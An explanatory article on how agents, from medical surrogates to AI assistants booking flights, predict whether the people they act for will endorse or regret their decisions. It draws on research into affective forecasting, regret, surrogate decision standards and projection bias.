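# How agents predict whether the person they act for will endorse or regret the outcome

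## What an agent has to predict when it acts for someone

An agent is a person or AI system that decides or acts for someone else, called the principal. The agent might be a daughter who consents to surgery for her unconscious father, a broker who sells a client's shares, or an AI system that replies to an email in the mailbox owner's name. Economists have long studied how to keep an agent's interests in line with the principal's. But even a well-meaning agent must predict how the principal will judge what it does, often before the principal can say anything.

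AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions have made the problem more common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures when users delegate to such systems, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. It warns that an agent may pass system evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the task. For example, an evaluation can check that a plane ticket is for the right city and day, but that doesn't show whether the traveller is glad to have it.

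Suppose Ruth has asked an AI assistant to get her to her cousin's wedding in Lisbon and has given it her card details. At eleven at night, the assistant finds a non-refundable seat for £200. The airline will raise the fare to £300 at midnight, and Ruth is asleep. The assistant can buy the seat now or wait and ask her in the morning.

If only money mattered, the assistant could decide using one probability, the chance *p* that Ruth wants this flight. Buying now costs £200 for certain. Suppose that if the assistant waits and she does want the flight, she will pay £300. Waiting then costs £300 × *p* on average, so buying is cheaper whenever *p* is above two-thirds. This works only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. An assistant that puts *p* at 80% in cases where travellers want the flight half the time will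 keep buying tickets when it should wait.

The harder question is what "wants this flight" means.

### Five things to predict

It could mean any of five things, and the evidence for each arrives at a different time.

| What the assistant might predict | In Ruth's case | When anyone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What she would say if the assistant woke her and asked | Tuesday night, at the price of waking her |
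| Momentary approval | Whether she accepts the booking when she sees it, before she knows its consequences | Wednesday morning |
| Later endorsement | Whether, after living with the outcome, she judges that the assistant was right to buy | After the trip |
| Regret | Whether she wishes, after the event, that she or the assistant had chosen differently | Any time afterwards, and her answer may change |
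| Welfare | Whether she is better off than if the assistant had waited | Never directly, since the other course did not happen |

These can easily differ. Suppose an assistant predicts only that Ruth would choose to buy a £200 ticket for her cousin's wedding, and buys it without asking her. The prediction is right, but she wakes to an unexpected charge and complains. Her cousin then postpones the wedding, and the £200 is lost. She doesn't regret the ticket, because she would have bought it herself, but she doesn't agree that the assistant was right to buy it without asking.

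Suppose an agent proposes a dawn flight to Lisbon to a woman who would have chosen the afternoon one, and she accepts because the price is good. The early start spoils her first day there, but she never thinks about the booking again. She approved the flight beforehand and made no judgment about it afterwards, which a developer could easily mistake for endorsement.

Later endorsement can also occur without prior agreement, immediate approval or a good outcome. In one version, Ruth would have told the assistant to wait, she grumbled on Wednesday, and the postponement cost her the fare, but she later concludes that buying was sensible given the information the assistant had. In another, she would have refused, and she objects in the morning and goes on objecting. The purchase has left her better off, but she never learns that the flight sold out at breakfast and that she would otherwise have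 missed the wedding.

Regret without any of the other four is just a bad purchase. A person can endorse a decision and still regret its outcome. If the fare drops to £120 on Friday, Ruth may think the assistant was right to buy on Tuesday and still wish it had waited.

Patients with kidney failure who choose between forms of dialysis often focus on immediate medical effectiveness, according to *Divergent directions of bias*, a paper on how younger and older adults forecast their feelings. The treatment becomes more of a burden with repeated sessions, so a patient may approve of it at first and not endorse it later. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* opens with a story about two equally effective drugs for kidney cancer. One was taken for three ten-day periods with two months' rest between them, and the other for thirty days without a break. Patients preferred the continuous drug because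 they wanted to get the suffering over with, while their doctors thought it inhumane to deny them the rests. The story came from a representative who was promoting the continuous drug. It illustrates how a principal's choice can differ from an agent's idea of the principal's welfare, but it doesn't show how common such differences are.

If the agent waited until morning, it could ask Ruth for her choice instead of predicting it. Ruth would then be making the other four predictions herself. Her answer would depend on an affective forecast, a prediction of how she will feel about a future event, and such forecasts are prone to systematic errors. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) sorts the known errors into mistakes about how intense a feeling will be, mistakes about how long it will last, and projection.

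Impact bias is people's tendency to predict stronger or longer-lasting feelings than they later report. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) attributes this to people underestimating how much other events will occupy them and failing to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened.

Projection means using one's own present preferences to predict those of another person, or of oneself in another state. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* describes how people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found that people predicted their partners would decide much as they would themselves.

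### Regret about the ticket and regret about not being asked

Psychologists use "regret" more narrowly than most people do. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, define it as the emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that their situation would be better if they had decided differently. Regret involves self-blame, so people feel it only about outcomes they were at least partly responsible for. When they weren't responsible, they feel disappointment or anger instead. In an example Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow from the psychologist Janet Landman, the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, and the child feels disappointment while the parents feel regret.

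On that definition, Ruth cannot regret the assistant's purchase, but she can regret handing over her card or giving a vague instruction. For delegated decisions, it is more useful to define regret broadly as the wish that whoever made the choice had chosen differently. The narrow definition still matters for measurement. In an earlier study of customers dissatisfied with a service, Zeelenberg and Pieters found that regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. If users of AI agents behave the same way, which would need its own test, a developer who counts complaints will miss the people who blamed themselves for trusting the product and left.

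People also regret different things. In *Regret in Decision Making*, Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) proposed that regret has two components, the sense that the outcome compares badly with what might have been and the feeling of being to blame for a poor choice. The second can occur without the first. For example, a guest who drives home from a party slightly drunk may well regret it the next morning, even after arriving safely.

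Delegation regret is close to this second kind, but it is about who had the authority to decide, and a person can feel it even when the result pleases her. Even if the assistant compared every fare and reasoned flawlessly, Ruth can still object that it was her card and her decision. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) introduced the term and reported the reaction in students whose AI agent had sent an email without first showing it to them.

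Ruth's past bookings may reveal a lot about which flights she likes but very little about whether she minds finding a purchase already made, so predicting that takes different information. Suppose she minds as much as she would mind losing £100. Buying now then costs her the equivalent of £300, the same as waiting, even when *p* is 100%. The assistant can at best break even by buying unasked, however well it knows her taste in flights.

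### The two standards in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of testing predictions made on someone else's behalf, because such predictions are unavoidable there. Unconscious patients cannot say how they want to be treated, and many have left no advance directive, a document that records those wishes beforehand. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for them. Law and medical ethics offer two standards for the decision.

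Under substituted judgment, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a surrogate who must decide whether a comatose patient should start dialysis, and who tries to work out what the patient would have decided in those circumstances. According to *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025), most clinical ethicists have at some point asked themselves, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?"

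The best-interests standard tells the surrogate to choose what would be good for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and best interests to beneficence, the duty to do good. Courts have traditionally read the best-interests standard generically, asking what a reasonable person would want and considering goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. The standard doesn't require this generic reading, since what is good for a person may depend on their particular attachments.

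Under the orthodox legal view, a surrogate follows an advance directive if there is one. Otherwise, the surrogate infers what the patient would have decided from their past choices and values, and decides by the patient's best interests only when this is impossible, as with someone who has never been able to make such decisions. The American Medical Association's code of ethics puts these standards in the same order.

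In England and Wales, by contrast, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone who decides for a person lacking capacity to act in that person's best interests, which the Act's official notes expressly distinguish from substituted judgment. The decision-maker must still consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. *Managing mental incapacity in the 20th century*, a history of the English court that handles these cases, records that the Law Commission, the government's law-reform body, preferred best interests in the 1990s but added elements of substituted judgment to make it less paternalistic. The names of the two standards are a poor guide to how personal the prediction is. According to the same history, the court in the Whitbread case of 1816, an early instance of substituted judgment, paid little attention to the individual and considered what a reasonable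 person would be likely to decide.

The UK Supreme Court (2013) made the modern English test even more personal. Doctors had asked for a declaration that they could lawfully withhold three invasive treatments from a gravely ill man, Mr James, if his condition worsened. The court held that decision-makers had to consider the matter from his point of view, and it rejected any suggestion in the appeal judges' reasoning that the test was what a reasonable patient would think. "Recovery" meant regaining a quality of life that he would regard as worthwhile. His wishes did not have to prevail, however. The court also remarked that people who can decide for themselves no doubt often choose against their own interests, so correctly predicting someone's choice does not establish that the choice is good for them.

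Under the Act, the decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to have capacity later, in case the decision can wait until then. Most patients in the surrogate literature have no foreseeable prospect of regaining capacity, but Ruth will have it at seven in the morning, and waiting until then to decide about the flight costs £100.

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate predicts what the patient would choose, and under best interests, the surrogate judges what would be good for the patient. Neither standard depends on whether the patient will later endorse or regret the decision. A patient who will never regain consciousness will make no later judgment to predict. Dementia is harder because the patient still has wishes, which may differ from her earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and asks, while competent,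 that nobody prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has it, she enjoys gardening and music and no longer wishes to refuse treatment. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives authority to her earlier self once she has lost the capacity to act on her convictions, while Agnieszka Jaworska gives it to the present woman for as long as she still values anything. A surrogate therefore has to decide whose judgment counts before trying to predict it.

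### What researchers compare the predictions with

A prediction can be judged only against some measure, and researchers have used very different ones. Psychologists can ask people to forecast a feeling and then ask them weeks later what they feel. Researchers who work on AI models may use a person's on-the-spot rating, or hindsight feedback, which is a rating given after the person sees the real or simulated consequences. Results on one measure do not carry over to another, so an assistant could match Ruth's stated choices nine times in ten without anyone knowing how often she was glad afterwards.

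Most surrogate studies compare the surrogate's prediction with the patient's stated choice about a hypothetical situation. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that the ideal comparison would be with what patients want while incapacitated, but there is no way to find that out. Researchers therefore ask people who can still decide to imagine, for example, that they have had a major stroke, have been in a coma on a breathing machine for months, and are unlikely to wake, according to their doctor. They then ask whether the person would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. *Substituted judgment* (1991), an early example, compared predictions by relatives and primary-care providers with chronically ill elderly patients' choices about resuscitation, both in their current health and with progressive dementia. By 2007 Shalowitz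 and colleagues had 16 such studies to review, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

*When Life Imitates Art* (2014), a chapter on surrogate decisions at the end of life, calls these "Newlywed Game" designs, after the television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and attributes their dominance to the privileged place of substituted judgment in law and bioethics. Asking the patient makes sense as a check if a surrogate's duty is to choose as the patient would. But the patient's answer is also a forecast, because it concerns a condition he or she is not in, and so it is open to impact bias and projection. Nobody in these studies goes on to receive or forgo the treatment, so there is no outcome to endorse or regret.

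A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a surrogate may predict correctly and then decide otherwise. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of the apparent inaccuracy may also have come from differing attitudes to risk. If a study records only the surrogate's decision, researchers cannot tell whether the surrogate predicted wrongly or predicted correctly and decided otherwise. Batteux and colleagues avoided this problem by separately asking their 153 participants to decide for themselves, to decide for their partners, and to predict what their partners would do.

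A computer that replaces the relative is judged by the same standard. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a forerunner of the patient preference predictor, a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. A clinician would enter the patient's circumstances and characteristics, and the program would estimate the patient's preference from the preferences of similar people. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a first, crude version on the same hypothetical choices that earlier researchers had used to test surrogates, so a high score would show that it predicts what people say they would want.

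## Experiments on predicting one's own feelings and regret

Psychologists have been testing affective forecasts since the 1990s. In the usual design, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and to predict how happy they will be a few days later. A few days after the election, the same people rate how happy they are. Someone who predicts 3 out of 9 and later reports 6 has overestimated how unhappy the loss would make them. Some laboratory versions use separate groups, so that one group imagines losing a game and another actually loses it. This prevents people from repeating an earlier answer to be consistent, but researchers can compare only group averages and can't tell whether any particular person forecast well.

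Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, describe evidence that impact bias comes partly from focusing on the event and forgetting what else will be happening. In an earlier study, college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The error shrank but did not disappear when, before predicting, they considered how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and time with friends.

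The other proposed cause is that people overlook their ability to explain away bad outcomes. A man who is turned down for a job may decide within a week that the firm was badly run, without having expected to think so. If this is right, people should be especially poor at forecasting regret, because regret involves self-blame, which a good excuse removes.

### Near misses and missed trains

Most people expect to feel worse about missing a flight by five minutes than by an hour, because they can more easily imagine having caught it. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) tested that expectation in four studies.

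The first experiment was a contest based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Students ordered household products by price in two different ways and bet on one ordering. A loss was narrow if the rejected ordering was correct, and clear if both were wrong. Students who forecast their feelings expected more regret after a narrow loss than after a clear one, but students who actually lost narrowly felt no more regret than those who lost clearly.

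The other three studies were of subway riders, who overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after clearly missing it. *Errors in Affective Forecasting* (Stager, 2010) describes one of these studies, in which researchers found people in the station who had just missed their trains. Those who had missed by moments reported no more regret than those who had missed by several minutes.

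The errors were fairly large. Levine and colleagues later calculated that forecast and reported feelings differed by 0.69 standard deviations in the contest and 0.81 in the first subway study. By convention, 0.5 counts as a medium difference and 0.8 as a large one. The subway findings are harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign riders to miss a train, and people who miss one by seconds may differ from those who arrive later. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid future regret may be paying for emotional protection they don't need.

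Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the contest's design had reduced losers' regret. The students had competed for a $40 Harvard T-shirt, but losers were promised a decal worth about a dollar, and they rated their regret three minutes after hearing the result. Fernandez-Duque and Landers offered $10 for winning and nothing for losing, and asked about regret immediately after the result. Players marked their answers on a 225-millimetre line, and the averages were as follows.

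| | Imagined the loss | Experienced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow loss | 104 | 146 |
| Clear loss | 69 | 66 |

This time, people underestimated how much a narrow loss would hurt. Those who imagined losing knew there was no money at stake, however, and may not have tried very hard to picture it. So Fernandez-Duque and Landers had another group take part as real contestants and forecast how much they would regret a narrow loss. This group's average forecast was even lower, at 87.

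The players then played a card game in which nine cards out of ten paid a dollar and the tenth wiped out all their winnings. After turning over as many cards as they had planned, they could stop or risk one more. Among those who had actually lost the first game narrowly, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined losing that way. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how people use the word "regret".

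The result is less secure than the table suggests, however. Twelve of the thirty players who lost narrowly did not believe some part of what they had been told, and Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded them. Those twelve had reported much less regret, averaging 95. Putting them back would lower the group's average from 146 to about 125, which is still above the forecasts, but the gap would be roughly half as large. (The researchers excluded sceptics from the other groups too, though fewer of them.)

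Timing may explain some of the conflict between the two contests. Stager compared people who failed a task alone with people who failed it in a group. Their regret differed when they reported it immediately, but not after a delay. This fits the idea that people need a little time to explain a failure away. Timing doesn't explain the subway result, because Levine and colleagues classed the first study's question as immediate and still found a large overestimate. Fernandez-Duque and Landers suggest that riders may have felt better because missing the train gave them a chance to earn money by answering a questionnaire, but they did not test this.

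Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found errors in both directions. In their first experiment, people who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. They also had a good excuse, because their offers had been sensible. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, people who had negotiated more greedily were more prone to regret.

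In the second experiment, students who had just finished a piece of coursework predicted how they would feel if the mark was above, at or below what they expected. Most students got good news, and those whose marks were higher than expected had overpredicted their rejoicing and marginally underpredicted their regret. The underprediction may be weak evidence about regret in general. Someone who imagines an unexpectedly good mark will presumably forecast almost no regret, so almost any error would have to be an underprediction.

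Sevdalis and Harvey advise people to discount the regret they anticipate when they make decisions. This advice is reasonable for someone who will have a good excuse and some time to find it, but the narrow losers in the 2008 contest would have been more accurate if they had predicted more regret.

In all these experiments, people judged their own performance, and nobody had handed the decision to an agent. Stager's experiment comes closest to delegation because people in a group share responsibility for a failure. People expected to feel less regret about failing in a group than about failing alone, but those who actually failed felt about the same regret either way. Whether the same holds for someone whose agent made the whole decision is unknown, and a group member who helped with the task is a poor stand-in for a principal who took no part in it.

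### Whether the question creates the error

Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent impact bias comes from researchers asking two different questions. Immediately after describing an event, such as a preferred candidate winning an election, researchers ask people how happy they will feel in general. People naturally take this to mean how happy they will feel about the win. Days later, researchers ask them how happy they are without mentioning the election, when they may be thinking about something else.

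To test this, Levine and colleagues followed 394 American students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half forecast how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half forecast how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to the forecasts. Obama's supporters forecast 7.4 out of 9 on the general question and 7.5 on the specific one.

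After Obama won, the accuracy of students' forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Students who rated their happiness in general showed the usual bias. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had forecast, and McCain's supporters were less unhappy than they had forecast, by 1.44 standard deviations. Among students who rated their happiness about Obama's election, McCain's supporters felt almost exactly as bad as they had forecast, and Obama's supporters felt slightly better than they had forecast.

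In a separate group, three-quarters of the students who answered the general forecasting question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when they thought about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to correct this misreading with students who were about to take a midterm exam. Before the general question, they asked the students how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grades disappointed them, the average error fell from 1.9 points to 0.6, so the wording explained much, but not all, of the error in this experiment.

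These errors are in averages, but an agent needs to predict how one person will feel. When students in the exam experiment predicted how they would feel about their grades, their average forecasts were almost perfect. Those with disappointing grades had forecast an average of 4.3 and later reported 4.0. But the correlation between each student's forecast and later feeling was only 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to the breadth of "lower than expected", which covered everything from a slightly worse grade to outright failure. The correlation in the election experiment was 0.89, but that figure combines both candidates' supporters, and knowing which candidate a student supported would have been enough to produce much of it.

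Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants. The table shows the average overestimate in standard deviations, grouped by what the researchers asked after the event and when they asked it.

| Question after the event | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 was clearly different from zero, so Levine and colleagues concluded that people are fairly accurate about their feelings towards an event, even after a delay. The 0.37, which is the figure most relevant to later endorsement, is weak support for that conclusion because its uncertainty range runs from just below zero to 0.78. It is based on seven studies. Five found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80, and two found underestimates.

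The scheme also doesn't suit regret very well. Levine and colleagues classed a question as general if it didn't name the event, so they put the regret studies in the top row. But someone asked about regret minutes after losing a contest is probably thinking about the contest. Combining results can also hide opposite errors. The coursework experiment appears in their data as a single small overestimate of 0.16, although its students overpredicted rejoicing and slightly underpredicted regret.

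Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected the analysis. They said Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted the claim, misclassified studies, miscoded some of them, and merged conditions that researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. They argued that the claim had no support once these errors were corrected, and that the new experiments were open to other explanations. Levine's group replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held even with the exclusions and recoding that Wilson and Gilbert wanted. Their further analyses also ruled out focusing on the event as the explanation for their experimental results.

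The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, but they disagree about feelings towards the event itself. The election and exam experiments are the better evidence because they kept the event the same and changed only the question, so their results don't depend on how anyone coded 84 older studies. They make a good case that the question's wording matters. But they followed people for a week at most, which is too short to show that forecasts stay accurate over the months in which someone might come to endorse or regret a decision.

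Some longer-term evidence comes from an extreme case. Doré and colleagues (2016) found that people were strikingly accurate in predicting how they would feel about the September 11 attacks one, two and seven years later. They were forecasting feelings about an event that had already happened, and their present and remembered feelings partly explained their accuracy. Ruth would be in a similar position on Wednesday morning, once the ticket was in her inbox, but not on Tuesday night.

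*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* reports two studies of ordinary days. In one, 209 people forecast their feelings for the coming week and for each following day, then rated their mood nine times a day and again each evening. In the other, 69 people named an unpleasant event each day for two weeks, forecast how it would make them feel, and reported that evening how it had. People could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, though they sometimes made small errors about how good or bad they would feel. This is encouraging for an assistant that handles meetings and errands. However, people expected the events they made forecasts about, so the findings may not apply to surprises such as an unexpected credit card charge.

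### Using other people's experience

A person can predict how an event will feel by asking someone who has been through it, instead of imagining it. Psychologists call this surrogation, although the other person makes no decision, unlike a medical surrogate.

Walsh and Ayton's *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (2009) describes an experiment in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately, even though 75% of the participants believed the profile would be more useful.

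Outside a laboratory, people usually have both kinds of information. Someone choosing a hotel, for example, sees photographs and reviews. To see what people do with both, Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people to imagine a diagnosis and predict how happy they would be after a year. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another learned only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. The third group got both the description and the average rating.

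People who read only the description made the gloomiest predictions, those who saw only the patients' rating made the most cheerful, and those who saw both came in between. Even people who saw only the rating of 6.5 predicted that they would be less happy than that. In further experiments, Walsh and Ayton varied the number of patients behind the rating and the length of the scale, but people still discounted the rating. They seem to have assumed that they would react differently from everyone else.

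Walsh and Ayton conclude that the patients' reports made forecasts more accurate, but none of the participants went on to develop kidney disease. They measured accuracy by how close each forecast came to 6.5, a figure two of the groups had been given, so anyone who copied it would have scored perfectly. If other people's experience is a good guide, the experiment is good evidence that people give it too little weight. The speed-dating study is better evidence that it can be a good guide. How well patients' ratings predict a particular person's life with an illness depends on how people adapt to illness and how much that person resembles the patients.

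### What an agent can learn by asking

Suppose Ruth is awake after all, and the assistant can ask her how she will feel if it buys the ticket. If it checks with her after the trip, it should ask about the ticket again in the same words. If it asks how her month has been instead, she will seem to have overestimated her feelings, mostly because the question changed.

She may be better at predicting which of two outcomes she would mind more than at predicting how much she would mind either one. The diary studies suggest this, although the results on missed trains show that people can get comparisons wrong too. An assistant could therefore ask whether she would rather lose £200 on an unused ticket or pay £300 in the morning for one she needs, instead of asking her to rate her distress. It still wouldn't know whether she would object to it buying a ticket without her permission.

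If she does put a number on it, the assistant can work out how much an error would matter. Suppose she says that missing the £200 fare would bother her as much as losing £60. If we ignore any regret about an unwanted ticket, waiting then costs £360 × *p* on average, where *p* is still the chance that she wants the flight. Buying is better whenever *p* is above 56%, instead of 67%. If missing the fare would really bother her only as much as losing £20, the threshold would be about 63%, so her mistake changes the decision only if *p* is between 56% and 63%. When the assistant is nearly sure that she does or doesn't want the flight, it can use her forecast without correcting it.

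The experiments don't provide a standard way to correct her predicted regret over the £60. Her regret may be sharper than she expects when she first sees the new fare, and milder a week later, once she has decided that nobody books flights at midnight. An assistant should give more weight to the later reaction if it cares about later endorsement, and to the first if it wants to avoid an angry message at seven in the morning.

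Ruth may also misjudge the value of being able to change her mind. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found that people come to terms more readily with outcomes they can't change, and that they don't foresee this. She might pay extra for a refundable ticket because she expects to be happier with it, then spend two weeks wondering whether to cancel. The refund would still be useful if her cousin postponed the wedding, so the assistant should base the extra amount it pays on how likely that is, and be wary of paying more for peace of mind.

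Other travellers' experience could help where Ruth is least able to imagine how she will feel. If she has never taken a dawn flight, the assistant can tell her how people who took this one felt about it afterwards. She will probably give their reports too little weight, particularly if she has also seen the departure time. The assistant could give them more weight in its own prediction, but it would then be assuming that she resembles the other passengers, so it should first check whether they also had a wedding to attend that afternoon.

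## Experiments on predicting another person's preferences and feelings

A human agent predicting how a traveller will feel can usually consult his own reactions more easily than those of other passengers. If he would hate to wake up to an unexpected £200 charge, he will tend to expect her to hate it too. That guess may be sensible or seriously mistaken, depending on what else he knows about her.

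### A formula for projection

Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a formula for how people predict their own future tastes:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here *c* is what the person will consume or experience, such as a meal, *s* is the state she will be in at the time, such as hungry, and *s′* is the state she is in now, such as full. Then u(c, s) is how much the meal will be worth to her when she is hungry, u(c, s′) is how much it would be worth to her now, and ũ is her prediction of u(c, s). The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she projects her present tastes onto her future self. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects her future tastes to be the same as her present ones. In between, she foresees the direction of the change but underestimates its size.

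Suppose Ruth has just had lunch and is deciding whether to order a £15 meal for her flight. The meal would be worth £4 to her now and £20 when she is hungry on the plane. If α is 0.4, she predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × £20 + 0.4 × £4, or £13.60. So she doesn't order it, and she regrets that when she gets hungry on the plane.

In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) extended the formula to predictions about someone else. The prediction is a weighted average of the other person's true preference, with weight 1 − α, and the predictor's own present preference, with weight α. Suppose Ruth's brother, who has also just eaten, is ordering for her. He dislikes airline food so much that the meal would be worth only £1 to him. With the same α, he predicts that it will be worth £12.40 to her. Ruth's own error came only from being full, but her brother's also comes from a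 lasting difference in taste.

An experiment with coffee mugs gives a rough estimate of α in predictions about other people. Researchers gave mugs to some participants and asked for their lowest selling price, then asked participants without mugs for the most they would pay. They rewarded each side for correctly guessing the other's price. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, sellers wanted $6.37 on average and buyers offered $1.85. Sellers guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would want $4.39. If prices stand in for preferences, α is about 0.46 for the sellers and 0.44 for the buyers. Both sides knew that owning a mug affects the price people set, but they allowed for only a little over half of the effect.

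### Fresh and tired workers

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch ran a larger test with 1,566 people online. Workers counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds a round. Some did 5 rounds and others did 20. Each then named the largest number of extra rounds they would do for a bonus, and a computer drew a number from 0 to 100. Workers who had named at least the number drawn did the drawn number of rounds and got the bonus. The rest did no more work and got no bonus. Under these rules, a worker's best strategy was to answer honestly.

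Fresh workers were willing to do an average of 21.3 rounds for $2, or 10.6 per dollar, and tired workers 20.4 rounds for $3, or 6.8 per dollar. Part of the difference may come from the larger bonus, since people tend to do fewer additional rounds for each additional dollar. But Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch roughly estimate that the larger bonus alone would have lowered the rate only to about 8.7 rounds per dollar.

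Another 666 people guessed these averages and won 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the true average. They also did the counting task, and guessed after 5 rounds, after 20, or both. The table shows rounds per dollar. The last column uses only people's first guesses, so that earlier answers could not influence them.

| | Actual average | Guess by people in the same state | Guess by people in the other state |
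|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh workers | 10.6 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Tired workers | 6.8 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

Predictors who were as fresh or as tired as the workers were almost exactly right on average. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21%.

Projection explains only part of the fresh predictors' 50% error. They had never done 20 rounds, so they didn't know how tedious the task would become. Tired predictors had experienced both states, so their 21% is a cleaner measure of projection. If projection is equally strong in both directions, inexperience accounts for the other 29 points of the fresh predictors' error.

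Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch randomly chose when people would make their first guesses, so the differences between fresh and tired predictors can't be explained by their friends or personalities. If the researchers had simply asked people how much they would work and how much they thought others would, they would probably have found a correlation that was hard to interpret. Someone who enjoys counting symbols may know other people who enjoy it, or may reasonably treat her own reaction as evidence of theirs.

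The most telling evidence comes from 223 people who guessed about the same fresh workers twice. After 5 rounds, they guessed 21.6, which was almost exactly right. After another 15, they guessed 17.4, although the workers had not changed and the predictors had been in the same position themselves. The change also cost them money, because about a quarter fewer of their guesses were close enough to win the prize. People who had made no earlier guesses gave a similar figure, 16.9, which suggests that the lower guess was not due to the guess about tired workers that the 223 had just made.

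Only two of the three groups showed the expected underestimate. Members of the remaining group first guessed, while fresh, that tired workers would do 30.7 rounds. Later, when they were tired themselves, they guessed that fresh workers would do 22.5, slightly above the truth. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the high first guess raised the later one, which is plausible.

Tired predictors may also have learned that the task was worse than it first seemed, and forgotten that fresh workers didn't know this yet. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch think this explains only part of the result. They point to 298 workers who predicted, while fresh, that they would do 22.1 rounds for $3 once they were tired. That is close to the 20.4 rounds that other tired workers offered, so fresh workers don't seem to have been badly wrong about the task. However, the same 298 workers later offered only 17.0 rounds,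 which weakens this argument.

These 298 workers overestimated their own future willingness by 30%, while fresh predictors' guesses about other people were off by 50%. This suggests that people project more onto others than onto their future selves, but only if they were about equally unsure in both cases how tedious the task would become. If the workers had no such doubts about their own reactions, the whole 30% would be projection, more than the 21% for other people.

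The guesses in the table were accurate only as averages. Even when people were in the same state as the workers, a typical guess was off by 10 or 11 rounds, about half the true figure. They were also guessing the average of some 300 workers, not one person's answer. In an analysis that Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch had not planned, people who had called themselves extremely confident changed their first guesses more once they were tired, by 27% compared with 15% for everyone else.

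### Imagining oneself in the other person's place

In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) argue that people predict another person's preferences and feelings in two steps, and can go wrong at either. They first imagine how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for how they think that person differs from them.

In one experiment, people at a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water and predicted whether the hikers would more regret not bringing extra water or not bringing extra food. Water was the choice of 52% of people who were about to exercise and 82% of those who had just exercised, and so were hot and thirsty. Predictions about their own regret differed in the same way, with 61% choosing water before exercise and 88% after. The hikers were fictional, so nobody can say which group was more accurate, but people's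 predictions about someone else's regret clearly depended on how thirsty they were themselves.

Another experiment compared people's predictions with what people actually did. Researchers offered people $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of an audience, and 8% accepted. Among people in the same room who only had to imagine the offer, 31% thought they would accept, and they predicted that 36% of other people would. The error began with their predictions about themselves, because they underestimated how embarrassed they would feel. But people who faced the real offer still predicted that 31% of others would accept. They knew how frightening it was and seem to have thought that other people were less easily embarrassed.

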